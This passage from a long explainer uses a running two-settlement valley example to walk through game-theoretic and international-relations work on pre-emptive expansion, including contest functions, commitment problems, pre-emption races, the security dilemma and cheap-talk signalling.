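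The results so far are for wars that destroy nothing. If each war destroys more than half of what the two sides own, no ruler gains by attacking when γ is above 1, so everyone stays at peace. If wars destroy very little, the theorem about constant war still holds. In between, a rich ruler doesn't attack very small neighbours, because the gain isn't worth the losses, or neighbours almost as strong as he is, because they would be too likely to win.

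A small kingdom can therefore act as a buffer between two large ones. Dziubiński and colleagues give the large kingdoms resources of 10 and 9, set γ at 16, and let each war destroy 20% of the two sides' combined resources. Suppose the small kingdom has 1. The ruler with 10 could easily conquer it, but he would be left with 8.8 and a new neighbour with 9. If the two large kingdoms shared a border, he would attack the other one at once. Peace lasts as long as the small kingdom has less than 1.79, and above that one of its neighbours attacks.

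War can also become more likely when it is more destructive. In the example of the central kingdom, suppose each war destroys 20% of the resources involved. An outer ruler who attacks the centre now expects 1.08, still more than the 1 he has. The other outer rulers no longer want to fight on, since that would leave each of them with 0.77 on average. The first attacker can therefore take the centre and keep it, because the threat of escalation that had deterred him is gone.

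A ruler who must divide his forces among several borders may avoid conquest for fear of overextension, or may conquer more so that he has fewer borders to guard. The 2017 draft by Dziubiński and colleagues gives an example of four kingdoms in a row with resources of 15, 10, 5.5 and 9, with γ at 2 and losses of 15% per war. If the second ruler could use his whole strength at any border, he would conquer the third kingdom and stop. If he has to divide it, he does not attack, because the 13.2 he would have after the conquest could not protect both ends of his new territory. But if losses are 14%, he conquers both the third and fourth kingdoms, which leaves him with one border to guard. Balfour's complaint about the gateways of India fits this last case rather well.

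Nobody seems to know what γ is in real wars. Dziubiński and colleagues looked for clear evidence and found none. They cite the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who thought an army almost never lost to one half its size. That would fit a γ of 4 or more, but he was describing armies in battle, and a country with twice the wealth may not be able to field twice the army. Nuclear weapons probably lower γ, because a fairly small arsenal can ruin a much larger enemy.

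### How much power is enough?

Scholars of international relations have debated the same question with little mathematics. Realists, who explain the behaviour of states by the lack of any authority above them, divide into two camps. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the main statement of offensive realism, John Mearsheimer argues that a great power can never be sure of others' intentions, or of how much strength it will need later, so the safest course is to become the only great power in its region. Defensive realists follow Kenneth Waltz, who argued in 1979 that states want above all to keep their position, and that a state that gains too much power drives others to unite against it.

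In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder (2002) is puzzled that Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree when they start from almost the same assumptions. He traces the disagreement partly to their views on the value of additional power. Waltz thinks each addition makes a state safer by less than the one before, until more power is no longer worth acquiring. Mearsheimer thinks a state with a marked lead has more reason to expand, because it is better able to. The 2017 draft by Dziubiński and colleagues suggests that decisiveness (γ) could settle the dispute, because Mearsheimer's offensive realism fits when γ is above 1 and Waltz's defensive realism fits when it is below 1.

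That suggestion doesn't quite work for states that only want safety. If γ is 2 and a rival has resources of 1, going from 1 to 2 raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Having 3 raises it to 90%, and having 4 raises it to only 94%. Even with high decisiveness, each addition beyond equality adds less safety than the one before, as Waltz says. Mearsheimer's best answer is that the rival may not stay at 1. If it reaches 4, a state that also has 4 is back to even odds. Their dispute then depends on how fast a rival could grow and whether other states would notice in time to catch up.

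The formula also treats attackers and defenders as equals, which defensive realists say is not the normal case. According to *The Best Defense* in The National Interest, they expect states to stop well short of hegemony where geography, technology or social organisation favours the defender. Such conditions are called defence-dominant, meaning that a resource is much easier to hold than to seize. If walls make each defender count double, the westerners have even odds against easterners who farm the whole valley. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and tests the idea on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. But he also thinks that attackers have the advantage less often than leaders believe.

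Mearsheimer's strongest evidence is that Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union all looked for chances to expand and, he finds, became more aggressive as they grew stronger. Snyder replies that it would be hard to choose a more aggressive set of states, and doubts that security was always their main motive, especially for Nazi Germany. Germany was also quiet between 1871 and 1900. Mearsheimer explains this as waiting for a better moment, but that kind of explanation could reconcile the theory with the behavior of almost any peaceful state. Britain and the United States are harder cases for him, since neither tried to conquer Europe at the height of its power. He attributes this to the difficulty of moving armies across water, while Snyder wonders whether they simply had no wish to conquer Europe.

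Defensive realists can point out that coalitions eventually crushed the most ambitious expanders. Mearsheimer answers that such coalitions are hard to form, and that Germany took a calculated risk and came close to winning. That shows that Germany's defeat alone does not prove the attempt foolish, but it hardly shows that the attempt made Germany safer. Mearsheimer himself wrote in 1990, in a passage Snyder quotes, that the "costs of expansion usually outrun the benefits before domination is achieved".

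### Does conquest add to power?

A lead can compound only if the winner can use what he takes. Van Evera calls resources cumulative if controlling one helps a state gain control of another. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he hypothesizes that war becomes more likely as resources become more cumulative. In *Causes of War*, however, he counts cumulative resources among the conditions that rarely exist today, though policymakers often believe they do and fight wars as a result.

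The three-ruler example shows how much of the spoils must be usable. Suppose a conquered kingdom adds only a share k of its resources to the winner's strength. The first fight then leaves its winner with 1 + k, and attacking both neighbours in turn beats waiting only if

(1 + k)^γ > 2

If γ is 2, k has to be above 41%. If γ is 4, 19% is enough, and if γ is 1, even 100% is not quite enough. So a ruler needs to know how far a lead in resources helps in war and how much of a conquest he can turn into resources.

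Many scholars assumed that k was close to zero for modern societies because nationalist populations would resist, strike and commit sabotage. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, tested this on the German occupations of the two world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can profit from conquering industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. Nazi rule in Western Europe is his strongest case. Where occupations brought in little, as in Belgium during the First World War, he blamed a lack of ruthlessness.

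Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that resistance is not inevitable but finds two weaknesses in Liberman's evidence. Liberman studied only countries that an invader had conquered and then tried to exploit, and a people that is easy to conquer may also be easy to exploit. France fell quickly and supplied Germany with a great deal, but Britain might have been a much worse possession. The second weakness concerns the Soviet empire, Liberman's only case from after 1945. One estimate put its cost at up to 3% of national product in 1980, almost two thirds of it spent in Eastern Europe. Liberman replies that the subsidies were smaller than what the East European states spent on their own armies, which served Soviet defence. Brooks doubts that those armies would have been loyal in a war.

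As Brooks points out, Liberman did not count the cost of the fighting or the response of other powers, and he grants that conquest usually doesn't pay once these are included. He also left out strategic benefits, such as removing a dangerous neighbour, which are the main reason for pre-emptive expansion. His evidence therefore bears on k, the share of captured resources that a conqueror can use, but doesn't show whether the conqueror ended up safer. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* cites two of his own cases in which expansion provoked other powers. Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia brought it into conflict with the far stronger United States, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to NATO and an expensive arms race.

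Economic change may have lowered k since then. Van Evera argued that a modern economy needs a free flow of information, which an occupier would have to cut off to keep control. Liberman answered that computers and cameras also help the police. Brooks finds this answer effective and relies instead on arguments that apply even if nobody resists. He argues that investors won't risk money under a conqueror who might seize it, and that close supervision discourages new ideas. A captured factory may make only the gearbox of a car whose engine comes from another country. When Iraq took Kuwait in 1990, it found that the money in the banks had already been transferred out electronically. No advanced country has been conquered recently, so Brooks reasons from economic theory, and he limits his conclusion to the most advanced economies.

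Few of these objections apply to an empty valley. It has no workers who might resist and no investors who might leave, so its owner could in time use nearly all of what it produces. But it produces nothing when it is captured. To create fields there, the westerners must first use timber and labour that could have gone into their own walls, which may leave them weaker than before for some years.

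## Why take early instead of waiting?

If the westerners must put timber and labour into the valley years before they benefit from it, they would normally do better to wait until they need the land. But waiting can leave them worse off, because by next year the easterners may be too strong for any agreement to restrain, or may already be in the valley.

### Promises that do not survive a change in power

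War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is nearly always some way to divide it that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states that understand this still go to war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because nobody can make the side that will be stronger later keep its word.

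Suppose the two settlements share a salt deposit that will yield 1 a year for ten years. If they fought over it now, the westerners would have a 50% chance of winning all of it. The easterners are growing, so from next year the westerners' chance would be only 20%. A war costs the westerners 1 whenever it happens, and to keep the sums simple, salt counts the same whether it comes early or late. For the westerners, war now is worth

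0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

If the westerners wait, they can get at most the whole yield of 1 this year. Next year nine years of salt will be left, and fighting for it will be worth only 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8 to them, so the easterners will have no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 to the westerners, which is less than attacking now is worth, so they attack.

Both sides would have done better to share the salt equally every year. Each would have had 5, which is more than either side can expect from war, since the easterners would lose something in a war too. The easterners would gladly promise equal shares today, but the westerners know the easterners would gain by breaking that promise next year.

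Neither side in this story is mistaken about the other, and the westerners do not expect an attack. As Fearon puts it, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would still never have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the price of oil. The westerners can therefore take less comfort from learning that their neighbours are not conquerors, because those neighbours may still drive a harder bargain when they can.

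The shift in power need not be dramatic. In the salt example, the westerners attack if their chance of winning will fall below 44% next year. For a resource that yields 1 a year for ever, Fearon derives the condition

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is what war costs the declining side, and δ (delta) is the value today of 1 unit received next year. If δ is 0.9 and c is 1, an increase in the rising side's chance of winning from 50% to 57% is enough to cause war.

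These results assume that the stronger side keeps everything that peace saves. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, allows the rising side to concede more, down to what it could get by fighting. If war costs the easterners k, they could expect 0.8 × 9 − k = 7.2 − k from fighting next year, so they might leave the westerners as much as 1.8 + k of the remaining salt. With this year's yield, peace could then be worth 2.8 + k to the westerners. War still follows if k is below 1.2. In general, Powell shows, peace fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 2.2, because what the easterners could expect from war rises from 5 − k to 7.2 − k, and the surplus is 1 + k.

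The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the westerners' chance fell from 50% to 20% by five percentage points a year, the easterners could keep the peace while conceding only what they had to. They would let the westerners have 0.95 of the first year's salt, 0.85 of the second year's and less each year after that. Each payment would make waiting another year as good as fighting, and the payments would add up to 4, the value of an immediate war. If the whole fall came in one year, even all of that year's salt would be too little to make up for it.

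The easterners therefore have a reason to limit their own growth. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, which reduced their incentive to attack it. The westerners could also protect themselves by building a fort in the valley. If the fort kept their chance of winning at 50%, equal shares of the salt could last, and they would get 5 instead of the 4 they can expect from war. A fort that cost less than 1 would therefore be better than fighting. But if it raised their chance to 80%, the easterners would have the same reason to attack early, and if war also cost them 1, they would attack before the westerners finished building.

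It is uncertain how often this motive alone has caused wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and they would have had little reason to trust a Russian promise to leave Austria alone in the Balkans once Russia was stronger. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but it is hard to blame the war on that fear alone.

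Fearon also argues that an advantage to striking first can cause war even when neither side is growing. In his example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Peace fails if attacking first, rather than second, improves a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stakes. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that talks instead of shooting gives its opponent the chance to shoot first. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to cause a war. The leaders of 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons.

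### When the disputed land is itself a source of power

Unlike the salt, a valley full of farms might help whoever holds it win a war. If the westerners give up part of it, they will be weaker when the easterners ask for the rest. Even so, Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that the westerners often should not fight for the first field.

In his model, one state proposes a division of all the territory in each period, and the other accepts it or fights. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much land each held in the previous period. If small changes in land change that chance only slightly, and the land can be divided as finely as the states like, war never happens. The proposing state always keeps its demand just small enough that fighting is not worthwhile for the other. Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics".

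Suppose the easterners make the demands, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, all the land together yields 1 a year, and a war would destroy 1 worth of value for the westerners, whoever won. If a yield next year is worth 90% of the same yield now, the easterners can take 1% of the land each year. Westerners who start with half will have nothing left after fifty years, and at no point would they have gained by fighting. They would give up more at first if land had no effect on the chance of winning, because the easterners could then take 10% at once, but the easterners could never take more.

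That outcome depends on γ, the contest function's measure of how decisive resources are. If γ is above 1, the side that starts with less land will usually lose nearly all of it, a little at a time, so an early lead in land can decide which side survives. If γ is below 1, the concessions lead to a stable and roughly equal division from almost any starting point. Later bargaining then gradually removes the early lead, and the westerners would have fortified the valley for a temporary gain.

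In Fearon's model, war again becomes possible if the land includes a mountain pass or river bank that sharply improves its holder's chances of winning, or if the land cannot be divided. One side must also prefer war to the present borders. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed.

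In the 1996 model, even a very small jump in military strength can cause a war between patient states. Powell traces this to the assumption that war causes only a one-time loss, which is trivial to a state that cares enough about the distant future. If war instead permanently destroys a share D of what is at stake, the jump must be at least D/(1 − D) to cause one. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the value, the land must change the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Few valleys can matter that much on their own, so westerners who say they must not lose this one should be able to explain what makes it a gateway.

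### Racing for land that nobody owns

Waiting can also fail because someone else claims the resource first. *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) sets out a simple model of when to claim an unowned resource. The numbers below are invented but fit that model.

Claiming a piece of land costs 200, for clearing and fencing. From the day of the claim, the land pays a rent that would be 2 a year today and grows by 3% a year whether or not anyone has claimed it. The discount rate is 5%. Rent from year T onwards is worth 100e^(−0.02T) today, since 2 divided by the difference between 5% and 3% is 100. The cost is worth 200e^(−0.05T) today. A claim in year T therefore gains

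V(T) = 100e^(−0.02T) − 200e^(−0.05T)

Somebody with no rivals chooses the year in which V is highest. There the slope of V is zero:

2e^(−0.02T) = 10e^(−0.05T)

This gives e^(0.03T) = 5, so T is about 54 years. By then the rent has reached 10 a year, equal to the yearly interest on 200. Before then, a claimant earns more by keeping the money than by collecting the rent. The claim is worth about 20.5 in today's terms.

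Now suppose that many people could make the claim at the same cost. If one of them plans to wait until year 54, another can claim the land in year 53 and take nearly the whole gain, so someone else will go in year 52. This continues until V is zero, which happens when e^(0.03T) = 2, in about year 23. The winner pays 10 a year in interest for land that at first brings in 4, and the later profits only just make up for the early losses. Economists call this rent dissipation: the cost of racing to claim a resource uses up its net value. Here the whole 20.5 is lost, even though no one fought or destroyed anything.

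Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied the same kind of race between firms. With two firms, the threat of pre-emption makes leading worth no more than following, because if leading were better, the follower would move slightly earlier than the leader. The second firm to adopt a technology can still profit from it, so the first may profit too. But a settlement that reaches the valley second may get nothing, and then the first settlement's gain also falls to nothing. Fudenberg and Tirole find, however, that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at the late date that suits them best.

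A firm that repeatedly wins the race to act early may still not profit from it. Riordan and Salant (1994) describe markets with fierce price competition in which the same firm adopts every new technology first, but the present value of its total profit is zero.

Differences between the claimants reduce the waste. If the westerners can claim the land for 200 but the easterners would have to pay 240, the easterners will not come before year 29, so the westerners can claim it just before then and gain about 9. If the easterners' cost is 500 or more, the westerners can ignore them and wait until year 54. Lueck and Miceli add that if everyone knows who has the advantage, the others may not enter the race at all. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a tiny head start can keep rivals out of a patent race under some conditions,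 though not if a firm that is behind can leap ahead. The westerners may therefore have the least reason to hurry when they are plainly closest to the valley.

The best-known historical example is American homesteading. From 1862, the United States gave western land to people who lived on it and improved it for five years. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, criticised this as a wasteful race, while other economists whom Lueck and Miceli cite thought little was lost. Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, accept that the rush wasted wealth and ask why the government allowed it. They argue that settlers secured the land against other claimants, who at first included the Confederacy and foreign powers, and later were Native tribes whose land the government had taken on doubtful legal grounds. Once settlers had moved in, a court might award the tribes money,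 but it was unlikely to return the land.

That history also involves a commitment problem. Several tribes on the Great Plains had won large territories by treaty while they were strong. After the Civil War the balance of military strength shifted quickly towards the federal government, and Allen and Leonard find that the treaties were no longer self-enforcing. Much of the land that settlers raced to claim was unowned only because the federal government, now the stronger party, had stopped keeping the treaties.

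A court that can enforce claims can limit the waste by recognising, early on, claims that cost little to make. If a survey and a boundary stone costing 20 were enough to secure the land in the example, the best date to claim it would be today, even without rivals. Nobody would have to clear fields thirty years too soon to keep others out. The two settlements have no such court, so a boundary stone protects the westerners only if the easterners choose to respect it.

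### When a rival may or may not come

The westerners are seldom sure that they are alone or that they are in a race. Suppose that there is a steady risk, h, that a rival will arrive in any given year and take the land for good. The chance that the land is still free in year T is e^(−hT), so the westerners can expect

e^(−hT) × V(T) = 100e^(−(0.02 + h)T) − 200e^(−(0.05 + h)T)

Setting the slope to zero again gives the best date:

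e^(0.03T) = 2(0.05 + h) / (0.02 + h)

If h is zero, the right-hand side is 5, as it was for the sole claimant. As h grows, it approaches 2, the figure for open competition. With a risk of 5% a year, the best date is about year 35.

| Yearly risk of a rival | Best date to claim | Chance that the land is still free | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 54 | 100% | 20.5 |
| 1% | Year 46 | 63% | 12.5 |
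| 5% | Year 35 | 17% | 2.6 |
| 20% | Year 27 | 0.4% | 0.03 |

At a risk of 5%, the westerners should wait 35 years, even though they will probably lose the land in the meantime. Any claim before year 23 loses money, so if the rent is all they would miss, they have no reason to claim earlier than that, however likely a rival is to take the land first.

For pre-emptive expansion, one more quantity is needed. Let L be the harm that the westerners suffer when a rival takes the land, on top of the rent they miss. It could be the worse bargains they would have to accept from a stronger neighbour. The best date is then given by

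e^(0.03T) = (200(0.05 + h) − hL) / (100(0.02 + h))

With a risk of 5% a year, a harm of 100 brings the date forward from year 35 to year 25, and a harm of 200 brings it to year 12. If the harm is 260 or more, the westerners should claim the land at once, although the claim costs 100 more than all the rent they will ever collect. So a very early claim makes sense only as insurance, and its defenders have to show that L is large, not just that the land will be valuable one day.

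Treating the risk as constant is a simplification, since rivals may be making the same calculation. In *Potential competition in preemption games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) study two competitors who become able to act at secret, random times, so neither knows whether the other is a threat until that rival moves. They find that this secrecy tends to reduce the waste caused by racing to act first.

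### What the westerners gain by waiting

Waiting can make a claim cheaper. If better tools lower the cost of clearing by 2% a year, a sole claimant acts in about year 39, when clearing costs 92 instead of 200. It gains about 33, compared with 20.5 if the cost stayed constant. Competitors also act earlier than they would at a constant cost, in about year 14, but they still gain nothing because racing uses up the benefit of the better tools too.

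Delay also helps when the future value of the land is hard to predict, because a claimant who waits can avoid a bad investment. This is sometimes enough to stop a race. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms in a growing market. The firms invest together at the socially best date if demand is volatile enough, or if the market grows almost as fast as the risk-free interest rate.

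A rival can also make it too dangerous to wait and learn. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two players who can study a risky opportunity before deciding whether to take it. The first to take it gets more, and neither can see what the other has learned or done. A player without a rival would study whenever they seriously doubted whether the opportunity was good or bad, and stop once the evidence was strong enough. With a rival, fairly pessimistic players study for a while and then act at an unpredictable time, before they have settled those doubts. More optimistic players may not study at all, and each instead chooses at random between acting and giving up immediately. This can happen even when information is free, because time spent studying gives the other player a chance to go first.

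The westerners are in a better position than Bai's players because they can see the valley. Bai notes that hidden actions strengthen the urge to pre-empt. Unlike Bai's players, the westerners want to know whether the easterners will take the valley, and they can respond if they find out soon enough.

Numbers from Baliga and Sjöström's game show how early the warning must come. With a cost of 2, a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, westerners who had to decide today would take the valley if the risk was above one third. Suppose they think the risk is 40%, whether or not they take the valley. Taking it now is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 2 = −1.4.

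But they could also wait and watch. Let s be the chance that they see the easterners preparing in time to move in as well, which would limit their loss to 2. Waiting is then worth

−0.4 × (2s + 4(1 − s)) = −1.6 + 0.8s

This is better than taking the valley now if s is above 25%. If the westerners were 80% sure that the easterners would come, s would have to be above 87.5%. So a moderate fear of the easterners that would justify a fort if the westerners could decide only once may justify only a lookout if they have time to respond. At the 40% estimate, a patrol that raised s from 25% to 75% would be worth up to 0.4, a fifth of the cost of taking the valley.

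A state that waits to learn what its rival wants may get bad news, and get it late. Powell describes British policy towards Germany in the 1930s as partly a process of learning. British leaders were uncertain how much Hitler wanted, and with France they made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became increasingly sure that they couldn't satisfy him. But Czechoslovakia was a source of military power, so Germany had grown stronger while Britain was learning its aims. Waiting to see how much a rival will take is much safer when what it takes doesn't make it more dangerous.

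A patrol is also easier to withdraw than farms and a fort if the easterners turn out to be harmless, but a step that is easy to reverse may do little to keep a rival out. Martínez Ordóñez, in *The Advantage of Moving First Versus a First-Mover Advantage*, gives the example of a navy that could mine a stretch of sea. The mines would also endanger its own ships, so if both sides chose at the same moment, the navy would do better without them. But if it lays them first, and the enemy sees that it cannot get through without unacceptable losses, the enemy stays away. The navy has a first-mover advantage because the mines will still be there when the enemy decides. The westerners could instead keep the timber for a fort stacked at their own gate and build only when they had to, but this would work only if they were sure to see the easterners coming and could build faster than the easterners could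 cross the valley.

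## Does taking more provoke others, and can a defensive power reassure them?

A fort in the valley may keep the easterners out, but it also gives them good reason to trust the westerners less. Even if the westerners built it only for safety, the easterners can't see that motive. In the example from Baliga and Sjöström's game in which half of all sides take, 20% of sides are greedy and another 30% take out of fear. A side that sees its neighbour take should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the neighbour is greedy from 20% to 40%.

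The easterners may go further. According to Jervis, leaders who mean no harm often assume that everyone else knows it. If the easterners think nobody could fear them, they will conclude that only greed can explain the fort, so their estimate jumps to 100% and they put up a palisade. The westerners, equally sure that their fort threatens no one, see no innocent reason for a palisade and send more guards. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that any nation that saw the North Atlantic Treaty as directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only be evidence of Soviet aggression.

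The opposite mistake, taking an expansionist state for one with limited aims, can be worse. Jervis thinks that British leaders in the 1930s took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they explained the First World War. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state is a harder problem because of the security dilemma.

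In 1996, the political scientist Randall Schweller questioned how much of a security dilemma there is. A state that knows its rival is greedy is in danger but faces no dilemma, since reassurance would be pointless, and one that knows its rival only wants security has nothing to fear. On this view, the trouble comes from greedy states rather than from the search for safety.

The usual reply is that states do not know which kind of rival they have. Schweller is right that the fear has to start somewhere. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, if everyone knew that no side was greedy and that some were firmly peaceful, everyone would hold back. But even a small chance of greed can lead to much more taking. In one of the earlier examples, only 2% of sides were greedy, but 33% took. Jervis adds that even a state that knew its rival's intentions today would have to worry about the rival's next leaders.

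### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that how much one side's defences alarm another depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. Together, these two conditions give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | The most dangerous world. States that only want safety have to behave like aggressors. | Each side's defences still worry the others, but all can be fairly safe at once. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
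| Preparations look different | States can show that they mean no harm and can see an attack coming, but aggression may still succeed. | The safest world. Only aggressors have a reason to prepare an attack, so their preparations give them away. |

Suppose the easterners spend 100 on soldiers, and the westerners need to spend only 50 on walls to be as safe as before. If the easterners then need 25 to offset the walls, and each later response is also half the one before, the two sides together never spend more than 200. But if each side has to spend 20% more than the other just did, the amount spent in each round rises from 100 to 120 to 144 and keeps growing. A defensive advantage therefore limits an arms race even between sides that distrust each other.

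Leaders act on their beliefs about these conditions, and those beliefs may be wrong. In 1914 they thought attack had a large advantage and behaved as if they lived in the most dangerous world. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that defence was far stronger. Jervis thinks that if leaders had understood this beforehand, they would have been in the safest world, and even Germany, with strong enemies on both sides, could have protected itself without planning to attack.

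Fortifications that cannot move are the clearest sign of a defensive purpose, though in 1932 the Germans claimed that even French forts were offensive. Extra farmland is much harder to interpret. The same grain can feed guards or invaders, and a road that brings timber to a fort can also bring soldiers closer to the neighbours. Pre-emptive expansion therefore usually belongs in the top row of the table. If a wall at their own gate can protect the westerners, it will alarm the easterners much less than farms in the valley would.

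A state that can survive a mistake can wait for better evidence. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait to act until an aggressor had revealed its aims. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in smaller states' affairs. Similarly, if losing the valley would be unpleasant but not ruinous, the westerners can be less suspicious.

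### When taking makes the other side back down

Taking does not always provoke more taking. Two sides' actions are strategic substitutes if each takes less when it expects the other to take more. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a driver who is sure the other won't does better to swerve himself.

*The strategy and technology of conflict* gives conditions for each case. In its model, two sides hold shares of a disputed territory, and each can send forces across the line to claim more. A side that does so cannot turn back, because it would lose too much pride and reputation. If both sides move, they fight, and the winner takes everything. If only one moves, the other can give way or fight. The side that moves alone may be more likely to win a war than if both had moved, so it demands the most that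 the other will give up without fighting.

Suppose the valley is already divided equally between two equally strong sides. Each values its own half at 6 but its neighbour's half at only 2, because it needs the fields it has more than it needs new ones. A war costs each side 1, and a side that moves alone would win 80% of the time. If the other side fought, it could expect to lose

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 + 1 = 5.4

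The side that stayed put will therefore give up to 90% of its half to avoid a war, which is worth 1.8 to the side that moved. If both sides move, the odds are even and each expects to lose 3. A side is therefore better off moving, by 1.8 if its neighbour stays put and by 2.4 if its neighbour moves.

Moving also means losing soldiers and goodwill and facing sanctions. A side for which these losses total 2 moves only if it thinks the chance that the other will move is above one third. The two sides' moves are again strategic complements, and fear spreads as before. The table shows how this changes with the conditions, if every total loss between 0 and 5 is equally likely. The gains do not account for these losses.

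| Chance that a side moving alone would win | Cost of war | Gain from moving if the other stays put | Gain from moving if the other moves | Relation | Share that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | Substitutes | 17% |
| 80% | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | Complements | 41% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Complements | 43% |
| 80% | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Substitutes | 33% |

In general, actions are complements if war would bring fairly small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. This result also assumes that each side cares more about keeping its own land than about gaining the same amount. If the territory is a matter of prestige and cannot be divided, the actions are always substitutes. If each side fears a surprise attack that leads straight to war, rather than a move that gives the other side a chance to back down, the actions may be complements even when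 war would bring heavy losses.

The last three rows also show that a higher cost of war can make war either more or less likely. When the cost rises from 1 to 1.6, a side that faces a challenge gives up more to avoid fighting, so more sides challenge. Because war breaks out only if both move, this raises the risk of war from 17% to 19%. At a cost of 1.6, the side that moves second already gives up everything, so any further increase only deters sides from moving, and at a cost of 3 the risk falls to 11%. *The strategy and technology of conflict* suggests that the Cold War saw many provocations partly because challengers expected the other side to give way. Khrushchev, for example, supported the Cuban revolution apparently because he was convinced that the United States would back down.

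In the Cold War, each superpower largely conceded the part of Europe that the other's troops already occupied. China and India, by contrast, both pushed forces into empty mountain country along their disputed border from 1958. Neither could back down, and they went to war in 1962.

When actions are substitutes, fear of a rival is a poor excuse for expansion. In the last row of the table, every side that moves has a cost below 2 and would also move against a neighbour it knew to be peaceful, so no side moves only out of fear. Those with costs between 1 and 2 would hold back if they were sure the other side would move. Anyone defending pre-emptive expansion must therefore show that the sides are in a situation like that of the middle two rows.

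Before any challenge, a side can also try to influence its neighbour by building walls or farms. Walls that make a war less costly for the westerners usually help them, because they will then concede less, which makes challenging them less attractive. But walls can backfire if war would still be so costly that the westerners would give up everything to avoid it, and if actions are complements, meaning that each side is more willing to challenge when it expects the other to. In that case the walls mainly make the westerners more willing to challenge, and the easterners challenge too out of fear. Farms on disputed land can also backfire, because the westerners would lose all of them if they lost a war. They may therefore become more willing to hand over some farms to avoid one, which lets the easterners demand more.

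A successful challenge also leaves the neighbour that lost land with more to win and less to lose by trying to recover it. In a two-period example with equal sides, this stops far-sighted players from challenging at all in the first period, although each challenges 20% of the time in the second. Players who ignored the future would challenge 20% of the time in both periods. But the example leaves out the main motive for pre-emptive expansion, because territory taken in the first period does not make its owner stronger in the second. If it did, an early challenge would be more tempting.

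### Can the two sides simply talk?

The westerners could avoid building a fort if they believed the easterners' promise to stay out of the valley. But greedy easterners would make that promise too, since they want the westerners to stay out just as much as moderate ones do. In 2004, Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can still work, because some moderate sides choose to sound threatening.

Suppose the cost of taking is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A side that takes alone gains 1.25, and a side that holds back while the other takes loses 160. Only 1.25% of sides are greedy, but none is firmly peaceful, so without communication every side takes. Now suppose the two sides first exchange messages, each friendly or threatening. The table describes an equilibrium of this game.

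| Cost of taking | Share of sides | Message | What the side then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 (very tough) | 10% | Friendly | Takes |
| 10 to 20 (fairly tough) | 10% | Threatening | Holds back if the other also sent a threat, otherwise takes |
| Above 20 (peaceable) | 80% | Friendly | Holds back if the other was also friendly, otherwise takes |

A threat is useful to a fairly tough side because it removes all doubt about what the other will do. If both send threats, each learns that the other is not greedy, since greedy sides always pretend to be friendly, and both can hold back. If only one sends a threat, both take, and neither is caught unprepared. A side with a cost of 15 expects to lose 13.5 if it sends a threat. If it sends a friendly message, it expects to lose 14 by taking afterwards, or 17.5 by trusting sides that also seem friendly.

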